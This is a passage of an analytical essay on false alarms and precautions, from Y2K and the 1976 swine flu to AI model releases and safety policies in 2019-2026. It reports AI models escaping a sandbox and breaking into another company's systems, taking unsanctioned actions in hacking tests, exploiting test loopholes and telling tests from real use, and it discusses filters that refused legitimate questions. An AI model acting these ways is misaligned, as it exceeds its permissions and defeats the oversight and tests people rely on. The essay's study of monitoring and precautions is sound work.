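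But many of the feared faults did not exist. Around the end of 1998, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, to fail. Tests a year later pointed to 0.001 per cent. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), published three weeks before the date change, reported that a survey of Cambridge University's systems had found no fault that would have been serious if left until January.

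Y2K was many separate threats. Repairs prevented harm in some large systems that depended on dates, but checking office microwave ovens prevented none. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair. For most other systems, the evidence supports his policy of fixing faults only after they appeared.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus, similar to one found in pigs, spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It infected about 230 of them and killed one. Health officials feared a pandemic, perhaps like that of 1918. In March they recommended making enough vaccine for the whole American population, and President Gerald Ford agreed.

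*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of a programme that had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it in December after finding what appeared to be too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. Later estimates put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The pandemic never came, and the incoming health secretary dismissed Sencer as head of the Center for Disease Control.

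The vaccine was not the reason the winter passed without a swine flu epidemic. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, report that nobody isolated the virus outside the base and that it disappeared in February 1976, about seven months before vaccination began.

It's harder to say whether there was ever a threat. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* cites an estimate that each infected person at Fort Dix infected 1.2 others on average. In a simple model where infections happen at random, an outbreak starting from one such case still dies out about 69 per cent of the time. Luck could therefore have stopped the virus if only a few people carried it off the base. But soldiers lived in crowded barracks, so the virus would probably have spread less easily among civilians and may have had no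 chance of causing a pandemic.

To limit respiratory disease, the army routinely kept new recruits in their company areas for two weeks and on the base for four, which may also have helped contain the virus. If it did, the army averted an epidemic before anyone knew about the danger, and the expensive programme that followed was still unnecessary.

Officials could have prepared without vaccinating so early. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in "Reflections", a chapter of their 1978 study of the affair, that only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent. The government could have stored it and waited for a second outbreak. Leading sceptics claimed that they could then have planned and carried out the vaccination within two months. This seems optimistic, since the actual programme reached only about a fifth of Americans in ten weeks. However, people would have hurried if the disease had been spreading.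 Waiting would have avoided the cases of paralysis but risked vaccinating too late.

### The influenza pandemic of 2009

An influenza pandemic did arrive in 2009, but it was milder than many people had feared. In *How should we plan for pandemics*, Doshi quotes the World Health Organization's view that bird flu had led the public to associate any influenza pandemic with very severe disease. The warning that a new virus would spread around the world was correct, but people who had understood it as a warning of mass death thought it was false. By June 2010, Sandman's *Archive of Swine Flu Pandemic Communication Updates* described the charge of a "fake pandemic" as mainstream.

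Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. That count made the pandemic look smaller than it was, because most people who die of influenza are never tested. A 2012 study estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Vaccination explains little of the pandemic's mildness, at least in the United States, where most doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

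Officials had to choose before they knew any of this. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, 2009) describes the choice as one between the small but nearly certain harm of acting early, such as by closing schools, and a larger harm of unknown probability.

### Escaping by luck

In a near miss, people escape a real danger by luck, sometimes after taking no precautions. They may then conclude that precautions are unnecessary.

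In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested how people judge near misses. Participants rated the manager of a fictional spacecraft mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The lucky manager's ratings were much closer to the successful manager's than to the failed manager's.

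In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had already come through such weather undamaged were more willing to drive on. They were given the same odds as everyone else, but the danger seemed smaller to them.

Feeling safer after an escape can be reasonable when the odds are unknown. Suppose a driver thinks storms wreck either 10 or 40 per cent of rovers, with both figures equally likely. After three storms without damage, the chance that the lower figure is right rises from 50 to 77 per cent, and the expected risk in the next storm falls from 25 to 17 per cent. But if the driver already knows the risk is 40 per cent, three escapes should not make the next storm seem safer.

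How people describe a near miss also affects how cautious they are afterwards. In later experiments about hurricanes and other hazards, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Signs that disaster had almost struck, such as damage to a neighbour's property, could remove or reverse the effect. After the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, for example, an American official could truthfully have said either that the checks worked or that bad data had sent bomber crews to their aircraft, but the second description was more likely to get the computers fixed.

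### Making "it worked" a claim that can fail

Supporters and critics of a precaution can both explain almost any result. If nothing happens, supporters can say the precaution worked, and critics can call the quiet outcome proof of waste. If disaster strikes, supporters can say the government should have done more, and critics can blame bad luck. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, twenty-five years after the rollover to 2000, that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

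Predictions written beforehand make it harder to reinterpret a warning after the event. In July 1998 Anderson gave Britain a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption from Y2K, 15 per cent for lesser but significant disruption, 60 per cent for indirect harm from business failures abroad, and 20 per cent for no measurable damage. There was no measurable damage, so his forecast scores worse than one that gave that outcome 90 per cent. He had also told the university what would count as serious disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than 48 hours.

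In 1976, officials refused to estimate the probability of a swine flu pandemic. They called it a strong possibility with an unknown probability, so six months without another outbreak could not prove them wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the officials should have stated the odds, or at least said in advance what evidence would change their plan and what they would do instead. The officials could have agreed in March, for example, to keep the vaccine in storage if no second outbreak had occurred by September.

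Forecasters should also predict what will happen where nobody takes the precaution. Before 2000, a government could have picked 1,000 unimportant machines at random, left them without Y2K repairs and recorded how many failed. If none failed, the failure rate for machines of that kind was probably below 0.3 per cent. Australia's national Y2K effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official review was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Governments should pay for a review that does, commission it before the outcome is known, and give the job to someone who neither proposed nor opposed the precaution.

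Arland has no second border that it could leave undefended for comparison, but its analysts can list what they would expect to see under each explanation. If the call-up deterred an attack, Borland should have been moving fuel and ammunition forward beforehand, and should send them back once the reserves arrive. If the pontoons were for the floods, they should turn up in the villages. If Borland has only postponed the attack, its supplies may stay near the river after its troops go home, as much of Russia's heavy equipment stayed near Ukraine in 2021.

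## AI warnings and precautions so far

AI companies have several times held back or restricted a model because they thought it might be dangerous, and no catastrophe has followed. As with Arland's quiet month, the precautions may have worked or may have been unnecessary. But unlike Arland, which cannot test Borland, a company can test its own model and can sometimes find out within weeks whether part of a warning was right.

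### What has served as a warning

| Kind of evidence | Example | Who usually reports it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | A model finds and exploits unknown software flaws | The company that built it, or a government institute | The company, software makers, governments |
| Misbehaviour in testing | A model invents online identities during a security test | The company, or a government institute | The company |
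| Incident | Models break into another firm's systems | The company or the victim | Both firms, governments |
| Expert statement | A safety researcher resigns and explains why | Current and former staff, academics | Governments, company leaders |
| Dated forecast | AI agents might take over the internet within a year | Executives, researchers | Governments, company leaders |

A test result or an incident is an indicator, and it becomes a warning only when somebody uses it to alert a person who can act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this happening quickly. In early August 2026, tests over a few days showed that Astra, an unreleased model, was much better at hacking than earlier models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability, the highest on its scale, and it published that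 conclusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told the White House it would delay the model.

In this case OpenAI issued the warning, received it and paid for the precaution. That avoids having to get a message to the minister, but the people who judge the danger and choose how much evidence to publish also have a product to sell.

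Outside testers provide a partial check. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In one, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

The most influential incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet.

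Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company was also less confident in its assessment of its newest internal model because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

Staff warnings are harder for outsiders to check. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), which relies on a report by Axios, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed in November 2026 that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Outsiders cannot test those models to see whether the employees are right.

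A forecast with a date can still be hard to check. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That period ends in September 2027, but the absence of a takeover by then would not prove him wrong, because "might" gives no probability and companies may add the safeguards.

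### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages starting in May, and the full model in November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never appeared.

The precaution delayed the full model's release by nine months and damaged OpenAI's credibility with researchers who thought it was a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release was useful, because others could easily copy the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

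GPT-2 is the closest of these cases to a clear false alarm, because the harm still did not come after OpenAI lifted the precaution. Most of the later cases don't allow that comparison. The delay might have prevented some misuse during 2019, though other developers were already producing alternatives. Much stronger models later made machine-written propaganda and fraud common, so OpenAI may have misjudged this model but correctly predicted where the technology was going. It had warned of fake news and similar misuse, so the case provides little evidence about warnings of catastrophe.

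### Biological weapons in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. It added filters against dangerous answers and made the model harder to steal.

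OpenAI took similar steps. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level for biology, the level below "Critical", it outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. The next month, it applied the safeguards for the "High" level to its ChatGPT agent, again without definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

These precautions were fairly limited. Both companies kept selling their models, and the main drawbacks were the extra engineering and computing, and the refusal of some legitimate questions.

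Later evidence does not settle either case. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Veiga. This suggests that some users sought dangerous help, but not that they would have succeeded with it.

### Hacking in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not yet release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source groups access so they could repair their software first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave up the income from a general release.

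Within weeks there was good evidence that the ability was real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model flagged 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found 1,587 genuine. The false alarm ratio was about 9 per cent, far lower than for American tornado warnings, although the reviewers confirmed only 62 per cent as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

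Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic refused to release details. By 22 May, developers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and that volunteer maintainers were overwhelmed. It withheld details so that attackers could not use them. That is a sound reason, but withholding them also meant that outsiders had to trust the company's totals.

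Attackers can no longer use the repaired flaws, so the project may have prevented some attacks. Nobody knows how many of those flaws criminals would have found.

In June, days after Anthropic launched two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department imposed a much blunter precaution by ordering the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that restricting access by nationality alone was difficult. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

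The government worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. More than 80 security executives and experts replied that any model meant to write secure code needs the ability in question, according to jc-aiwiki (2026), a personal website that cites Reuters and Politico. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days and helped prompt the British government to study the consequences of losing access to American models.

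That summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its controls, partly because of Astra's test results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

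By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed its suspicion about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level. The company planned a general release but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The large training run had restarted on 28 August.

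### Why most cases remain undecided

| Precaution | Main cost | Was the dangerous ability real? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 withheld, 2019 | Nine-month delay | Yes, it wrote convincing text | Probably a false alarm |
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, 2025 | Filters, security, refused questions | Unproven at the time | Undecided |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards, 2025 | Filters, security, refused questions | Unproven at the time | Undecided |
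| Mythos Preview withheld, 2026 | Lost sales and up to $100 million in credits | Yes | Undecided, but may have averted some attacks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, 2026 | 19 days without Fable 5 | Yes, but experts disputed the danger | Undecided |
| Astra delayed, 2026 | Paused training and extra monitoring | Yes, confirmed within a month | Undecided |

Tests can confirm what a model is able to do, but a disaster also requires somebody to misuse the model, or the model to act on its own, and the defences to fail. Astra's results therefore show that OpenAI was right about the ability, but not that an attack was coming. Most of the safeguards are also still in place, so if no disaster happens, they may be the reason (the prevention paradox). Even without safeguards, a year without a disaster would be weak evidence that a model was harmless, just as Arland's minister could learn little from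 a month without an attack about whether Borland was hostile.

Experts also disagree about things that nobody can observe yet. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on a technology podcast made about AI. On the risk of human extinction, optimists and pessimists differed over forecasts and over what would cause what, such as whether people could recover from a failure. They rarely disagreed about present facts, so another test result will not resolve their disagreement.

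Anthropic expected many companies to soon build models as capable as Mythos Preview. If one of these models circulated for years without safeguards and caused little damage, the fears of 2026 would look exaggerated, though the damage might have been small partly because Project Glasswing's partners had already repaired software that attackers would have targeted.

### Accusations of crying wolf

Several critics accuse AI companies of something like the lie Aesop's shepherd boy told about the wolf. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued in November 2025 that activists had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for work on AI's existential risks to a few wealthy donors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks, who had by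 then left that post, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that only it could easily meet.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_, are also suspicious of the companies' motives, but for nearly opposite reasons. They argue that a company that says its product could destroy civilization is also advertising the product's power. In their view, such claims distract from present harms, such as surveillance and the strain that data centres put on electricity grids. They think that talk of "rogue" AI after the Hugging Face incident made an ordinary corporate security failure look like unpredictable behaviour by a machine.

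Amodei replied to his critics in August 2026, saying Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. He also denied that warnings were the main reason people disliked AI. He blamed a "crisis of trust" and accepted that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives cannot settle whether the danger is real. The programmer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create excitement, but he expected that the caution was justified for Mythos. Alarm is also not obviously good for business, since some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Amodei to tone it down.

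The AI researcher Katja Grace objects to the accusation of "crying wolf". On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she writes that people now use the phrase for any sincere warning about something that turns out fine. If a disaster is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, she argues, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to stop one disaster. She knows of nobody who predicted catastrophe from the earlier GPT models, but she thinks rushing to say so wrongly implies that a single mistaken warning would be shameful.

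Grace's arithmetic is the cost-loss rule. It is correct, but it could also excuse someone who warned of disaster every day. She recognizes this and proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. That would work only if the people issuing warnings stated probabilities, which companies avoid doing when they say they "cannot rule out" a danger.

### Have failed predictions reduced trust?

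No published survey or experiment appears to test whether failed predictions about AI have made people trust later warnings less. Polls showing distrust of AI do not measure this, because someone can distrust the technology and still believe the people who warn about it.

*The AI Industry Cried Wolf. This Time, It May Be Real*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company Datasaur, claims that years of excessive warnings had made people stop listening just as a real signal arrived. Its evidence is that the public seemed strangely calm about that summer's security breaches.

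Three weeks later, Fortune (2026) described almost the reverse. It reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2023 and the departure of two senior OpenAI researchers in 2024 had met with little public response. But it described the public as ready to listen by September 2026, citing interest from American senators and more than 100 million accounts on X. A cry-wolf effect would normally weaken the response as unfulfilled warnings accumulate. Yet Fortune's comparison is not a fair test either, because public anger about data centres had grown in the meantime and the dangers had become easier to see.

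An experiment could separate these influences by showing some participants a forecaster's failed prediction and others a successful one or none, then giving everyone the same new warning. Researchers should also vary whether the failed prediction came with a probability, since an event that was given a 5 per cent chance and didn't happen ought to damage the forecaster's credibility much less than one that was predicted to happen "soon".

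### Plans for acting on a warning

The leading AI companies have decided in advance, at least in outline, how they will respond to certain test results. OpenAI uses High and Critical levels, Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits these policies with clear triggers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

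OpenAI also has a rule for suspicious behaviour during training. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof applied by Arland's minister, who waited for proof that the threat was real. The rule is practical because a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

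But companies can rewrite their own rules. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development in February 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its policy that summer. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic's proposals would let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without them.

Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and lead people to demand looser standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. Something like this happened to Anthropic's filters. After customers complained about refusals, the company released updated models in September 2026 that would intervene in 85 per cent fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The percentage alone does not show whether the filters became more accurate or Anthropic merely made them less sensitive, accepting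 more missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, say that designers of monitoring systems must try to minimize both false positives and false negatives. They list five kinds of response to a danger that appears after a model's release:

- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering some of its abilities
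- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

The first four are partial steps, which a company can take on weaker evidence than a shutdown would need. O'Brien and colleagues imagine, for example, a company that limits how many requests customers can make per hour but exempts emergency services. They expect a company's fear of lost money, lawsuits and damage to its reputation to discourage such measures, particularly if competitors do nothing. They also acknowledge that the measures are largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

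Plans that involve several organizations are less developed. RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies recommends preparing in advance to detect, escalate and contain an incident in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls on governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, but lists what a suitable emergency plan would be among its open questions.

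Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would state what evidence would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would discourage companies from waiting for better evidence after the trigger, but a badly chosen trigger could force a company to respond to a false alarm.

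In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply without anyone raising an alarm or proving that a particular model was dangerous, so earlier false alarms could not weaken the case for each pause. But the rule would also delay the use of harmless models, and a fixed period might be too short for dangerous ones. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued in August that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Her approach fits the delay to the danger, but somebody still has to decide when the standards have been met.

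## How false alarms and fixed assumptions could delay action on AI

The failures to act on warnings of war suggest an argument about AI:

- Early warnings of dangerous AI will be ambiguous, and no disaster will follow most of them.
- Strong precautions, such as halting a training run, have visible costs.
- Each costly precaution that seems needless makes people slower to take the next one.
- A real emergency may leave little time.
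- Action may therefore come too late.

Critch and Krueger (2020) made this argument briefly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They feared that if people raised too many concerns about AI and human extinction that later looked unreasonable, the "cry wolf" effect could make the whole subject seem inflammatory. Their only evidence was a citation of Breznitz, who studied volunteers waiting for an electric shock. They also listed three other threats to good discussion that don't require a false alarm: party politics, secrecy about dangerous information, and the subject's association with science fiction.

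Critch and Krueger also cite research suggesting that climate scientists understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, fear of raising a false alarm could delay action even if there has never been one.

### Will the warnings be ambiguous?

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the approach of AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. A student alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 per cent of the time.

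Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing. He predicted that no advance in AI would have this effect, because experts could always dispute what it meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

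Yudkowsky also argued that experts often cannot see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered, and one chose a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best results were then between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months they had reached about 70.

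These examples show that an expert's confidence is weak evidence about timing. They do not show that a breakthrough is near, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when the breakthrough really was that far away. The delay he describes is not a cry-wolf effect, since the students in the smoke had not experienced a false alarm. But a false alarm could make such a delay worse, because someone who once ran from harmless steam has more reason to fear embarrassment.

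Grace (2021) agreed that embarrassment suppresses caution, but doubted that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks groups usually escape danger gradually, as when one person asks whether anyone can smell smoke, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Governments acted on ozone depletion, and biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, without any single event that convinced everyone.

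Grace also pointed out that fire alarms exist because people built them. Someone decided in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when it rang. A person who writes a cautious rule for others long before an emergency does not look frightened. The AI companies' plans for responding to particular test results use the same idea.

Events since then support part of each view. As Grace would have expected, OpenAI paused training in 2026 without waiting for general agreement that the danger was real. But experts still disagreed about what the test results meant, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

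### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar problem when they regulate AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

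Arland's minister faced the same choice on Monday, but she could send her reservists home after a false alarm. A bad AI law may stay in force for years, so the harm from acting too early could exceed the expense of the precaution itself. The minister could also expect better evidence by Wednesday, whereas waiting on AI may produce little evidence unless somebody pays to collect it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends starting with rules about process, which help governments and researchers identify and study risks. It warns that waiting for "enough" evidence could leave policymakers less able to act later. Such rules prevent little harm by themselves, but they can make later decisions better informed. They also commit a government to less than a ban would, so mistakes should be easier to correct.

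### Who notices the cost?

Mengesha argues that preparing for AI emergencies burdens a few organizations, which must slow their work, restrict their products or pay for spare capacity, while the benefits are spread across society. Each organization therefore has a reason to leave the preparation to others.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger began or how bad it would be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate. AI companies do not know how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, so they could fail to act together even if they had never experienced a false alarm.

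The public may barely notice some of the harm done by a needless pause in AI development. Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt to frontier AI development that might last decades, list slower benefits from AI among its drawbacks. But a patient who would have recovered with a medicine that AI helped discover will never know what they missed. Voters could overlook such harm as easily as a disaster that a pause prevented. AI companies and their investors will notice the lost sales, so a cry-wolf effect caused by expense is more likely among them than among the public.

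### Do false alarms about AI weaken later responses?

This is the least certain step in the argument, though some critics do treat failed predictions as a reason to ignore new ones. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, groups warnings about lost jobs and uncontrollable AI with failed promises from the wider technology industry, such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years.

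Both writers doubt the people giving the warnings, but they also distrust the industry for other reasons, so failed predictions may only have given them another argument. Jones also counts some warnings as false too soon. An undated warning that AI could one day escape human control has not failed just because five years have passed.

The public reaction to warnings about AI in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with a strong cry-wolf effect. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ball points out in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that such claims were not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014, and Stephen Hawking had warned of it regularly. Yet this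 time the claims set off a frenzied debate, and politicians rushed to respond.

Ball suggests that Coxon's accusation may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about the speed of change. But most of the earlier warnings had not led the public to pay for an expensive precaution, so the episode provides little evidence about how people would respond after a long halt that seemed needless.

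### How much time would there be?

Nuclear safety and public health authorities learned to coordinate over decades, partly from accidents and outbreaks. Mengesha doubts that the people governing AI can learn the same way, because the possible harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking. Some mistakes would also be permanent. Developers cannot recall a model that anyone can download, and Critch and Krueger note that humanity could not learn from an error that caused its extinction.

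Other dangers would develop slowly. Critch and Krueger describe a world where automated companies gradually take over the economy, and another where people become weaker by relying on machines. A government that ignored one warning about these dangers could still act on the next, although action might never seem urgent.

Speed also affects how quickly a warner can recover from a mistake. In the earlier example, Arland's analyst regained the minister's trust by correctly staying silent for three months. A company that issues a warning with every major model has no such quiet periods in which to rebuild trust, so its reputation may still be low when the real emergency comes.

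### Objections and replies

False alarms had at most a modest measured effect on how people responded to storm warnings, and other causes explain more of the delay in 1941 and 1973. But if a company board thinks a danger is only just high enough to act on, even a small loss of trust in warnings can change its decision, as it can for a cabinet deciding whether to mobilize.

Warnings about AI also come from companies, government institutes, academics and former employees, so one mistaken source need not discredit the others. But critics often treat "the industry" or "tech bros" as a single source, and the sources are not fully independent. For example, Barnett and Scher work at the institute Yudkowsky founded, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

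Having many sources also produces more false alarms. If ten independent warners each raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet months, the public will hear at least one false alarm in about 65 per cent of quiet months, even though each warner is fairly reliable. Three or more will raise a false alarm together in only about 7 per cent of quiet months, so a government should pay attention to how many independent sources agree.

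A better objection is that a false alarm about one model is weak evidence about a stronger one. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will become catastrophic within the next ten generations of models, and each generation is equally likely to be the first dangerous one.

| Harmless generations so far | Chance that any of the ten will prove dangerous | Chance that the next one will |
|---|---|---|
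| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Five false alarms should make people less worried about AI overall but slightly more worried about the next model. The exact figures depend on the assumptions that every generation is equally likely to be the first dangerous one and that a dangerous model would reveal itself. But the example shows why someone who laughed at the fears about GPT-2 in 2019 should not feel safer about a model released in 2026. The false alarm about GPT-2 is better evidence about OpenAI's judgement than about later models, but the public may not distinguish between the two.

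Companies can avoid much of the expense by taking graded steps, as armies do with alert levels. These steps work poorly against irreversible harms, and they need maintenance. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, continuous monitoring decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

Another intermediate step would be to build the worldwide "Off Switch" for AI before agreeing to use it. Barnett and Scher think this should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt the danger. But they also hope governments will eventually order a halt, so a sceptic could reasonably fear that building the switch would make it too easy to order one on weak evidence.

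The argument is therefore strongest when a few people make the decision, they paid for the last precaution themselves, and the evidence leaves them nearly undecided about whether to act. A company's board fits this description better than the public does.

### Assumptions that could work like the conception

A fixed assumption could also make a company or government act too late. The assumptions most likely to do this in AI have some evidence behind them, as the Israeli conception did.

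| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear warning will come before serious harm | Companies discovered the model break-ins of 2026 before any catastrophe | A serious incident that went unnoticed for months, or monitors that miss staged incidents |
| Good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use | Tests have correctly identified some dangerous abilities | A model that behaves worse when nothing suggests a test |
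| Today's safety methods will work on stronger models | Users now find it harder to obtain harmful answers | A method that works less well with each generation |
| People can always switch a model off | Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026 | A drill in which essential services fail without the model, or a model that resists shutdown |

The assumption that a clear warning will come most closely resembles Israel's mistakes. Zeira promised his superiors a warning but barely used the listening devices he relied on to provide it. A company that relies on monitoring can avoid this mistake by staging incidents without telling the monitoring team and recording how many the team catches.

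Tests of AI models are already hard to trust. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, report that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A company can check for this by giving a model the same task with and without clues that it is a test. If the results match, that supports the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, but doesn't prove it, because the model may have detected clues that the testers missed.

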